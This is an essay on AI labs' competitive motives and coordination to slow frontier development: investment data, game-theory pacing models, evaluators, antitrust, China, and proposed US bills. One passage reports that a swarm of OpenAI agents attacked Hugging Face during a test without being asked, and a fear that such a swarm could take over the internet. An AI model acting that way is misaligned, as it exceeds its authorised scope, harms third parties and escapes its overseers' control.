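Investors have succeeded in curbing Meta's spending before, however. Its shares fell by almost a quarter in a single day in October 2022, after it announced its spending plans for 2023. Within two weeks it had lowered the top of its forecast range for capital spending and laid off 11,000 people. When it lowered the range again in February 2023, the shares rose by more than a fifth. Zuckerberg had a majority of the votes then as well. The difference may be that he was defending virtual reality in 2022, or that Meta's revenue was falling then, whereas in 2026 it was growing by more than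 a quarter a year.

A larger test began on 5 November 2026, when the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5 percent and ended the day about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported that day that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending, but also about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

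All four hyperscalers published their October forecasts before shares fell, so those forecasts can't show the effect of the fall. If the companies spend less in 2027, that won't by itself show what had been driving them, because a fall in shares can make a company less able to act on its fear without making it less afraid. For example, a company that values a data centre at a 12 percent annual return, including what it would pay to avoid falling behind, will build if capital costs 8 percent and stop if it costs 13 percent, whether it fears OpenAI or a platform shift.

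The fall could still be informative if it hurts some developers much more than others. If OpenAI had to slow its research for lack of money while Alphabet and several others could carry on, the situation would be close to the freezing test. The pace of Alphabet's model development would then again be a better guide to its motive than its capex.

### A boom in ships

Companies can also overbuild because they pay too little attention to their rivals. Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson studied this in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), using data from 1976 to 2011 on dry bulk carriers, which transport coal, iron ore and grain.

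When trade picks up, ships are scarce and earn more, so shipowners order new ones. These take a year or more to arrive, and by then competitors' new ships have arrived too, which pushes earnings back down. Greenwood and Hanson found that high earnings coincided with high ship prices and heavy ordering, and were followed by low returns for the owners. In their estimated model, owners expect high demand to last longer than it does and partly overlook how many ships their competitors will order.

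An invented example shows how shipowners can overinvest without fear. Ten owners can each earn 60 a year per ship and need 40 to break even. Each new ship lowers the yearly earnings of every ship by 1, and each owner is considering ordering three. An owner who ignores the others expects to earn 60 − 3 = 57 per ship and places the order. An owner who accounts for half of the other 27 ships expects 43.5 and also places the order. When all thirty ships arrive, each ship earns 30 and every owner loses money.

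Heavy AI spending followed by poor returns could result from ordinary optimism about profit and a failure to account for competitors, which is nearly the opposite of fearing them. In that case, the pattern would not be evidence of fear of irrelevance or fear of rivals.

The comparison with shipping may not hold. The hyperscalers publish their budgets every quarter, so they can hardly overlook what the others are building, and they have signed contracts for much of their capacity. A new ship also makes competitors' ships less valuable, whereas a new data centre may help its owner train a better model and so give competitors a more urgent reason to build their own. But executives who know their competitors' budgets can still misjudge the result of everyone building at once. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft and Google are also building for rapid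 growth, and all three companies' forecasts can come true only if the whole market grows fast enough.

The price of renting AI chips may eventually help distinguish these explanations. If prices fall sharply because everyone's data centres open at once, companies that hadn't accounted for their competitors' construction should cut their orders, as shipowners did after freight rates collapsed in 2008. Companies that built because they feared irrelevance would have expected some idle capacity, so they would have less reason to stop.

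## Coordination that answers fear of a rival

A company that fears one particular rival would slow down if that rival did, so a promise from the rival to slow down could matter a great deal to it. For such a promise to work, each company has to be able to check that the other is keeping it, and believe that the other will continue to. Both also have to slow down, because a company that does so alone lets its rival get ahead.

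A developer needs less confidence that its rival will pace if it can detect cheating early. In the earlier assurance game, a developer should pace only if it thinks the probability that its rival will pace is above two-thirds. If early detection let it start racing again in time to raise the payoff of pacing against a racing rival from 0 to 1.5, a probability above one-third would be enough.

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, visibility doesn't help, because each player prefers to cheat no matter what the other does. But AI developers can change their speed at any time, so each can threaten to race tomorrow if the other races today.

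### When pacing needs no contract

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists who wrote *Racing to Ruin*, gives conditions under which this threat is enough. In its model, two firms each choose a speed between zero and full speed, and either can restart after pausing. Profits follow the earlier formula exp(*aA* − *bB*), where *a* is the gain from a firm's own progress and *b* is the loss from its rival's. The model assumes *a* is larger than *b*, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

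A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and public institutions. It advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, but above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. Pacing means advancing with the threshold.

Suppose *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.1, *g* is one-half, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. What the firms do then depends on the size of the hazard:

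- **Below 5 percent a year**, only racing is an equilibrium. Profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both pace, so pacing would cost 5 points of growth to avoid a smaller risk.
- **Between 5 and 10 percent**, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
- **Above 10 percent**, racing is no longer an equilibrium and pacing still is. Even if its rival will race forever, a firm with a small lead gains by pacing for a while, because it gives up 10 points of growth and avoids a larger risk.

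In general, the two limits are (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*, so faster safety work lowers both. If the threshold moved at four-fifths of full speed, the limits would be 2 and 4 percent, and two firms facing a hazard of 7 percent would no longer risk settling into a race. Safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, in addition to making AI safer.

Firms that put off pacing may lose the chance. Suppose the hazard is 7 percent, and both firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year and are already well above the threshold. To start pacing, they must first stand still until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. They will wait if it takes less than about 20 months, but otherwise they prefer to keep racing.

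The pacing equilibrium is also demanding for the leader, which has to keep to the threshold while its rival catches up at full speed. Both firms have to know where the threshold is, and nobody has measured it for AI. If one lab thinks safety research is further along than its rival does, its ordinary pacing will look like cheating to the rival.

### What competitors can't see

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed delay before a new model starts to earn money and competitors can observe it. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can race at full speed during the delay, and it keeps the lead it has built when its rival notices and starts racing too.

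With the same numbers as before, mutual pacing can survive the following delays:

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest delay at which mutual pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 4% | None, since the firms race anyway |
| 5.1% | 2.4 months |
| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely great enough to justify pacing. At a hazard of 7 percent, a firm has so much to lose from a race that it would keep to the arrangement even if it could cheat undetected for years. Executives who think disaster is fairly unlikely would be near the top of the table, where a few months of secrecy are enough to make cheating worthwhile.

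Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. These are outside experts who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access, so they can observe training as it happens. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the example of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

But evaluators' reports have to reach competitors. If an evaluator discovers a secret training run and tells only the lab's own board, the lab's rival still can't tell whether the lab has kept its promise. Evaluators might solve this by announcing whether the lab has kept to its limit without describing how its models work.

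Evaluators in one lab also give outsiders a view of only that lab. If Anthropic lets evaluators in and OpenAI doesn't, OpenAI has less reason to fear a surprise from Anthropic, but Anthropic knows no more about OpenAI than before.

### When faster news makes matters worse

*Racing to Ruin* also has a stricter setting, in which a firm that stops can't start again and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh show that if news travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though they would have stopped if they could see each other. If news travels fast enough, they eventually stop. But each would like the other to stop first, so they may go somewhat too far, by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

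In the main example, a firm's progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent, and if the race continues, a disaster occurs after one year on average. Because the firms have so much to lose, slow news by itself is a minor problem. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive.

Lack of trust is more serious. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. The table shows what each course of action is worth to a firm, in multiples of its current yearly profit, with a discount rate of 10 percent:

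| Average delay before the rival learns of a stop | Both stop on an agreed date | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a delay of four years, two willing firms can agree on a date and both stop. Waiting for proof is worth less because the firms would keep racing for years.

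If the delay falls to one year, it becomes better for each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Neither will stop first, because stopping first is still worth less than racing. Every equilibrium now ends in disaster, so better monitoring has made the outcome worse.

At three months, going first is worth more than racing forever because a willing rival will soon follow. Two willing firms are then no longer certain to race to ruin, but the guarantee is weak, since it only caps the chance of that outcome at 56 percent.

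In the example, this perverse effect appears only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. Below about 5 percent, no speed of detection prevents the race. Preventing it requires more trust when the danger is milder. If the hazard is 15 percent a year, and progress adds 10 percent a year to a firm's profit and takes 5 percent from its rival's, the minimum trust needed rises from 5 to 25 percent.

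The perverse case may be rare in practice, because few people would put the chance that a competitor would ever be willing to slow down below that level. But the temptation to wait for proof is probably common. An AI company whose chief executive publicly supports pacing can always wait for an evaluator's report on another company before changing its own schedule.

### From a petition to a speed limit

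The table lists the main public steps towards pacing in 2026.

| Date | Step | What companies promised | Who can check | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic Institute post | Nothing | – | – |
| July | Statement by lab employees | Nothing | – | – |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | The evaluators | A critical report |
| September | Replies by Musk, Altman and Hassabis | Support for the idea | Nobody | Bad publicity |
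| 29 September | White House Accord | Internal controls, audits and oversight by boards | Company staff, directors and auditors | No legal penalty |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers, where companies admit them | Bad publicity |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic will delay its next model and wait before using new ones for AI research | Evaluators at Anthropic | A critical report |

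The Anthropic Institute is the company's group for studying AI's effects on society. Its June post was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July employees' petition mentioned at the start, responded to the same prospect. Its signatories said the world lacked the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" and asked the American government to support work on them. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The petition eventually gathered 1,386 signatures.

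The signatories didn't promise to slow down, but a petition can help build trust between labs. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the middle range of the pacing model, a lab may race because it expects its rival to race, even if both would prefer to pace. Seeing the rival's chief scientist among the signatories might change that expectation. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

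Amodei made a proposal of that kind on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was playing a growing part in building the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

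Amodei's plan has three steps. Frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, whatever other companies did, but the limits on progress would come later and depended on others agreeing. Amodei said the limits would give companies and outside evaluators enough time to make models safe, without halting training.

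Within hours, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all agreed with the plan to coordinate, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Their agreement gave the other labs some evidence of their preferences, but it was not a promise to carry out the plan. A lab could continue at full speed without breaking its word, since the coordination its chief executive supported didn't exist yet.

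The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Nvidia among the companies at the meeting. The accord provides for four layers of controls and audits, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) notes that it leaves room for later legislation.

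"Morally binding" is accurate if it means that companies face no legal penalty. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could follow the accord perfectly while developing AI as fast as it liked. Good audits might still help with pacing later, because companies would already have people and procedures for checking one another's promises.

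The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November drew signatures from six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signatories set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Google's absence matters more to OpenAI than most of the others, because the pledge can't relieve OpenAI's fear of a rival that hasn't signed it.

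On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one new model. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first. Meta had released Muse Wonder in October. So Anthropic advanced the public frontier about eight weeks after its chief executive had called for a slower pace.

This did not break Anthropic's promise, which was only to admit evaluators. A company may also finish training a model well before releasing it, so these releases are better evidence of decisions made before September than of what the labs did afterwards.

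### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also reports that evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

Parekh writes that, in the meantime, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model.) Amodei suggested that the law set a wait of 60 to 90 days.

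A fixed wait has little effect when models take a long time to build. If a new generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds about 8 percent to that time. If AI shortened development to one month, the same wait would add almost half. Even if AI could build its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would limit a company to 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it to four to six. The rule would restrain runaway progress more than today's progress, which seems to be the intention. The real effect would be smaller because older models can keep helping with research during the wait.

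In Gan's model, the six-week delay would only slightly reduce a lab's chance of winning, from 50 to about 47 percent if the lab was level with its rival. The loss could be much larger if AI research is about to accelerate and the first lab to benefit can keep its lead.

Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected a rival to use the six weeks to ruin the company.

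Embedded evaluators could check whether Anthropic keeps both promises. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that their checks would be enough. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks take those supervisors seriously because the government can punish them. Evaluators at Anthropic can embarrass the company but can't fine it or close it down.

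The objection is a good one if the evaluators have to make Anthropic behave well. Their job is easier if Anthropic's competitors punish it for cheating. In the pacing model, the only penalty for cheating is that the rival starts racing again, so evaluators need only make sure that the rival finds out. But that penalty works only if the rival has already slowed down, and until then Anthropic risks little more than its reputation.

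### Antitrust law

Competing companies can't simply agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade in the United States, and an agreement to delay better products could easily be one. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting that they had done so.

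A concern for safety doesn't automatically excuse such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers had no authority to decide otherwise.

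Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and suggest a way to structure safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington.

Companies can do a good deal without an antitrust exemption. Each can admit evaluators, publish safety research and set limits for itself. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. If Congress imposed a limit, competitors would not need an agreement.

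The promise that would best answer fear of a rival also faces the greatest legal difficulty. A company that says "We will wait 60 days if you do" assures its competitor that a wait would be matched, but regulators may regard such a public offer as an invitation to collude. Anthropic's unconditional 14-day wait is legally safer, but it gives OpenAI less reason to respond because Anthropic will wait whether or not OpenAI does.

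Amodei describes a way to get other companies to adopt safety practices without an agreement, which he calls a race to the top. When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic, he asks them to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for publishing a risk report, which requires little sacrifice, but it seems less likely to persuade a company to give up months of progress. The evidence is also Amodei's own account of his company's influence. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

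### Cartels and capture

Even a lawful slowdown could serve the companies more than the public. Trent writes that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat". The worry is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. If nobody may advance quickly, the leading companies keep their lead and might also save money.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. He also argues in his newsletter that Amodei's moral concerns can't be aligned with his financial interests, and notes that those concerns didn't lead Anthropic to delay its sale of shares.

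The profit formula from the pacing model helps distinguish a cartel from a safety agreement. If *a* is larger than *b*, the firms earn more by advancing together, so they would lose money by slowing down if AI posed no danger. If *b* is larger, progress mostly takes customers from the other firm. With *a* at 0.10 and *b* at 0.15, each firm's profit falls by 5 percent a year when both advance at full speed. The firms would then gain from a slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe, which makes an agreement between them more suspicious than in the first case.

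It isn't obvious which case fits AI. The cloud companies' growing revenue suggests that better models bring in new customers and don't just move existing ones between companies. But developers spend enormous sums on models that soon lose their lead, and a slower race would let them use each one for longer. They could have both motives at once. An agreement that raises profits can also prevent a disaster, so it isn't necessarily a bad idea just because Anthropic would gain from it.

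The details of a rule matter more than its sponsor's motives. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models delays the leaders and doesn't affect a small company until it catches up. Expensive audits for every developer would burden small companies more than the leaders. Amodei's own proposals have met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). They may do better in January, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Parekh expects disputes over who will write and enforce the rules.

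### China and the size of the lead

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because they must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In a publication about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

The best open models, which are Chinese, were only about four months behind the best American models in June 2026, so American labs have little time to slow down before losing their lead. If they went at half speed while Chinese labs continued as before, the lead would be gone after eight months, and the American labs would have made four months' less progress than they would have at full speed. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. On these figures, American labs can't get that much time unless China also slows down or falls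 further behind.

Amodei wants to lengthen the lead with export controls on chips. These controls may also make an agreement harder, since China has little reason to trust a partner that is trying to hold it back. Amodei wants both, and in his second essay he argues for strict controls while supporting the White House's hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Parekh notes that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has opposed Amodei on China all year. Nvidia makes the chips, so Huang has an obvious interest in selling them.

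Chinese labs might also slow down without an agreement. A follower can copy the leader's published methods and learn from its products, so it has less to copy when the leader slows down. If they did slow down, the four-month lead would last longer than eight months. It would last longest if most of China's progress came from imitation, though a Chinese lab that caught up would have to rely on its own ideas anyway.

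Some critics think even a small slowdown is too dangerous. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Donald Trump, who had posted repeatedly about the importance of winning. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also finds Amodei's essay contradictory, because AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances may also be too powerful for the United States to control.

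These questions weaken the case for treating every month of lead as precious, but they don't remove the fear. Another American lab's promise won't reassure a lab that fears China.

### How far this tests the rival motive

A real version of the freezing test would require one company to slow down and its competitors to confirm that it had. No binding limit applied to any two competitors between September and November 2026, so nobody ran this test. The labs kept releasing models, which is equally consistent with fearing their rivals, fearing irrelevance, or never having meant to slow down. Their continued spending doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, for the reasons already given.

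Public support for pacing doesn't show which fear is stronger either, because a slowdown that includes everybody would relieve both the fear of rivals and the fear of irrelevance. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed a plan that would eventually cover every frontier company in the democracies, so none of them had to decide what to do if only one competitor slowed down.

Anthropic slowed down without waiting for OpenAI or Google to do the same, which counts a little against the idea that fear of either one controls its pace. But Anthropic was ahead at the time, the delay was short, and as a newly listed company with a reputation for safety, it had other reasons to announce one. In the pacing model, a leader also slows down when it hopes its rival will catch up and then match its speed.

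The response of Anthropic's competitors could be more revealing. If evaluators confirm the delay and Google DeepMind then postpones a training run, fear of Anthropic was probably part of why it had been hurrying. If Google DeepMind carries on, the result will be harder to interpret, because it may fear OpenAI more, six weeks may be too short to matter, or it may see a chance to overtake Anthropic.

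## Coordination that answers fear of irrelevance

A company that fears irrelevance would get little comfort from Anthropic's delay, or from any one competitor's promise to stop. Suppose the six possible entrants from the earlier example are AI developers, each with an independent 50 percent chance of drawing people away from search boxes within three years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 98.4 percent. If one of the six stops, the chance is still 96.9 percent. If the company had only one competitor, the same promise would cut the chance from 50 percent to zero.

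The search company would need many more promises to gain much time, because even with only two developers left, the overall chance is 75 percent. A limit that slowed all six equally would have to lower each developer's chance from 50 to about 11 percent to bring the overall chance down to 50 percent.

As before, these figures assume that each developer succeeds or fails independently. If they all succeed or fail together, for example because people either will or won't trust any assistant with their money, a pact changes nothing until the last developer joins.

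A pause by one developer matters more if the others learn from that developer's work. If its absence lowered the other five developers' chances to 30 percent each, the overall chance would fall to 83 percent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect a similar effect between countries, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing.

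Fear of irrelevance can be reduced in two other ways. In the earlier example, a company earned 100 a year if it had a good assistant in time and 20 if it didn't, so raising its chance of being ready by ten percentage points was worth 8. If a late company could rent a good model and still earn 70, the same increase would be worth only 3. If instead a limit on all developers halved the chance that the shift came in that period, the increase would be worth 4. With both remedies it would be worth 1.5, and the company would have much less reason to hurry.

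### Guaranteed access to models

A guarantee of access would require developers to sell their best models to anyone, including competitors, on fair terms and not to withdraw them suddenly. Apple has something similar because Google wants its models on the iPhone, but suppliers can more easily refuse most other buyers. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding software company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its models.

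Even Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had a serious gap. Willison (2026) describes a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, just when Microsoft needed them most. The clause appears to have ended on 27 April 2026.

The United States tried guaranteed access in telephone service. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the regional phone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices. By the end of 2004 competitors served nearly a fifth of the country's phone lines, many of them over leased equipment. But a court struck down important parts of the leasing rules that year, and the regulator then ended the most popular form of leasing. AT&T, one of its biggest users, stopped seeking new household customers in 2004, and one of the regional companies bought it the following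 year.

The guarantee lasted less than a decade, and companies that had relied on it were in trouble when it ended. An executive deciding whether to give up training a frontier model would want more certainty than that. The rule would also have to specify which model it covered, because otherwise a developer could sell last year's model to everyone and keep the newest for its own products. In 2026 access still depends on contracts, and the main American bills on frontier AI are about safety.

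### Interoperability and data portability

Interoperability lets different companies' products work together, and data portability lets users take their data with them when they switch. Both weaken lock-in. If users could transfer everything their old assistant had stored about them to a new one, a company that arrived two years late could still win customers.

In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the information they needed to make their servers work with Windows computers. Microsoft delayed, and in 2008 the Commission fined it €899 million for having charged too much for the information, though a court later reduced the fine slightly. The volunteers who write Samba, a free program for such servers, finally got the information in December 2007 for a single payment of €10,000. Samba survived, but Windows remained the leading system for office servers. The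 2004 order also required Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Hardly anybody bought it, and by then RealNetworks had lost its lead in media players.

It took nearly four years for Samba to benefit, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time. Voluntary standards have moved faster. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared way to connect assistants to other software, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. The protocol makes it easier to replace one model with another, but it doesn't transfer what an assistant remembers about its user. Courts have also started to act. In September 2025 an American judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, and Google appealed.

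### Open weights and public computers

Nobody can take an open-weight model away from its users. Linux, a free operating system, gave companies that sold servers the same security. IBM announced in 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the next year, which made it less dependent on other companies' operating systems. IBM could give away the software because it also sold machines and services. Sun Microsystems, which sold expensive servers with its own operating system, lost much of its business to cheap machines running Linux, and Oracle bought it in 2010.

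AI companies are similarly divided. Good open models would reassure Meta or a bank, which need a model to sell something else, but would alarm a company that sells models, such as Anthropic. A remedy for one company's fear of irrelevance can therefore make another's worse. Parekh notes that Amodei and Huang disagree over open-source AI as well as China. These different interests may be part of the reason, since Nvidia's chips can run anyone's models.

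Open models already give much of this protection to companies that are satisfied with quality slightly behind the newest models, as long as developers keep releasing open ones. But nobody can recall a model after releasing its weights, so open models also make any later limit on AI harder to enforce.

Governments can make access cheaper by buying computers and sharing them. American public supercomputing centres did this from the 1980s, and one of them, in Illinois, produced the web browser Mosaic in 1993. Several of Mosaic's programmers later built Netscape. Today's public computers are small next to those of the AI companies. JUPITER, which opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 chips roughly comparable to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 70 times as many at the end of that year. A computer like JUPITER is powerful enough to adapt an existing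 model to a country's language or hospitals, but not to keep up with the frontier.

Countries that fear exclusion have also begun to organise, although joining an organisation doesn't by itself give a country any chips. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. When China proposed the body in 2025, its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

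### Sharing the profits

Under profit-sharing, one company may still win the race, but the losers receive part of the proceeds. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate much of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. For example, if the world's annual output is $120 trillion, a company might promise 20 percent of any annual profit above 1 percent of that output, or $1.2 trillion. If it then made a profit of $2 trillion in a year, it would donate $160 billion. Companies are more likely to make this promise early, while each thinks it will probably never have to pay.

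The money would go to humanity at large, which could matter a great deal to a poor country but wouldn't help a search company that had lost its users. Companies could instead insure one another directly. If six of them put 30 percent of their AI profits into a pool and divided it equally, a company that earned nothing would still receive 5 percent of the group's total AI profits. The pool would be better insurance than Alphabet's stake in Anthropic, which pays off only if Anthropic does well, but antitrust authorities would probably object to the pool.

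OpenAI tried a related idea in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit. The cap ended with OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, before any investor had come near it. A company has most reason to escape such a promise when large profits begin to look likely, so the clause, which is still only a proposal, would need a court or another outsider able to enforce it.

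### OpenAI's promise to assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The pledge could ease fear of irrelevance among people who cared mainly about the outcome, because they would still have a part in it. It offered less to investors, since OpenAI didn't specify what it would get for its help. The American drug companies Merck, Squibb and Pfizer had a better arrangement when they pooled their penicillin research during the Second World War. Each company still had penicillin to sell, and the government was a certain buyer. By the Normandy landings in 1944, the industry was making enough for the Allied wounded.

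OpenAI would also have judged for itself whether a competitor deserved its help. In the example with six developers, several could approach the trigger at the same time, and the pledge gives no way to choose among them.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the pledge and the cap on returns together as ways to keep the company's incentives sound. By 2026 the cap was gone. Altman (2026) left the pledge out of *Our principles* and wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on the company's website in June, so OpenAI had not clearly withdrawn the pledge.

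Altman wrote in April that artificial general intelligence has a "ring of power" to it, and that the solution is to share the technology widely so that no one has the ring. Sharing it might reduce the fear of being shut out, but unlike the old pledge, it doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing.

### Licensing

Limits that apply to every developer could slow the platform shift itself. A government can require developers to get a license before they train or release a powerful model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI publicly argued for licensing in 2023, before Washington turned against regulation.

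The mood had changed again by late 2026. In September Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three later proposals, none of which overrides stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

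- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely, like MONITOR, on independent organisations to check the models.
- **The SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

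The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. It would create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, it would begin to limit the pace of development in mid-2028.

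Rules that exempt small developers could still allow the shift to happen. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the strictest tier of the July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which covered roughly five companies. In the example with six developers, a rule that completely stopped five and missed the sixth would still leave a 50 percent chance of the shift. Developers could also move their work abroad. American law can reach foreign companies that sell in the United States, but it can't stop a foreign developer from training a model and posting the weights online.

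Amodei's favourite comparison is with aviation. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he wrote before his September call for pacing, proposed that outside experts test frontier models and that the government have the power to block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Commercial flying is very safe, but the agency had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An organisation that AI companies hire to check their models could come under similar pressure from them.

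*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that blocking releases is a poor way to pace because a company can still do dangerous things with an unreleased model or have its ideas stolen. This objection is weaker when the concern is fear of irrelevance. Customers can't switch to an unreleased assistant, so a slow approval process would delay that switch somewhat. But every developer would still want a good model ready when approval came, so they might race just as hard in private.

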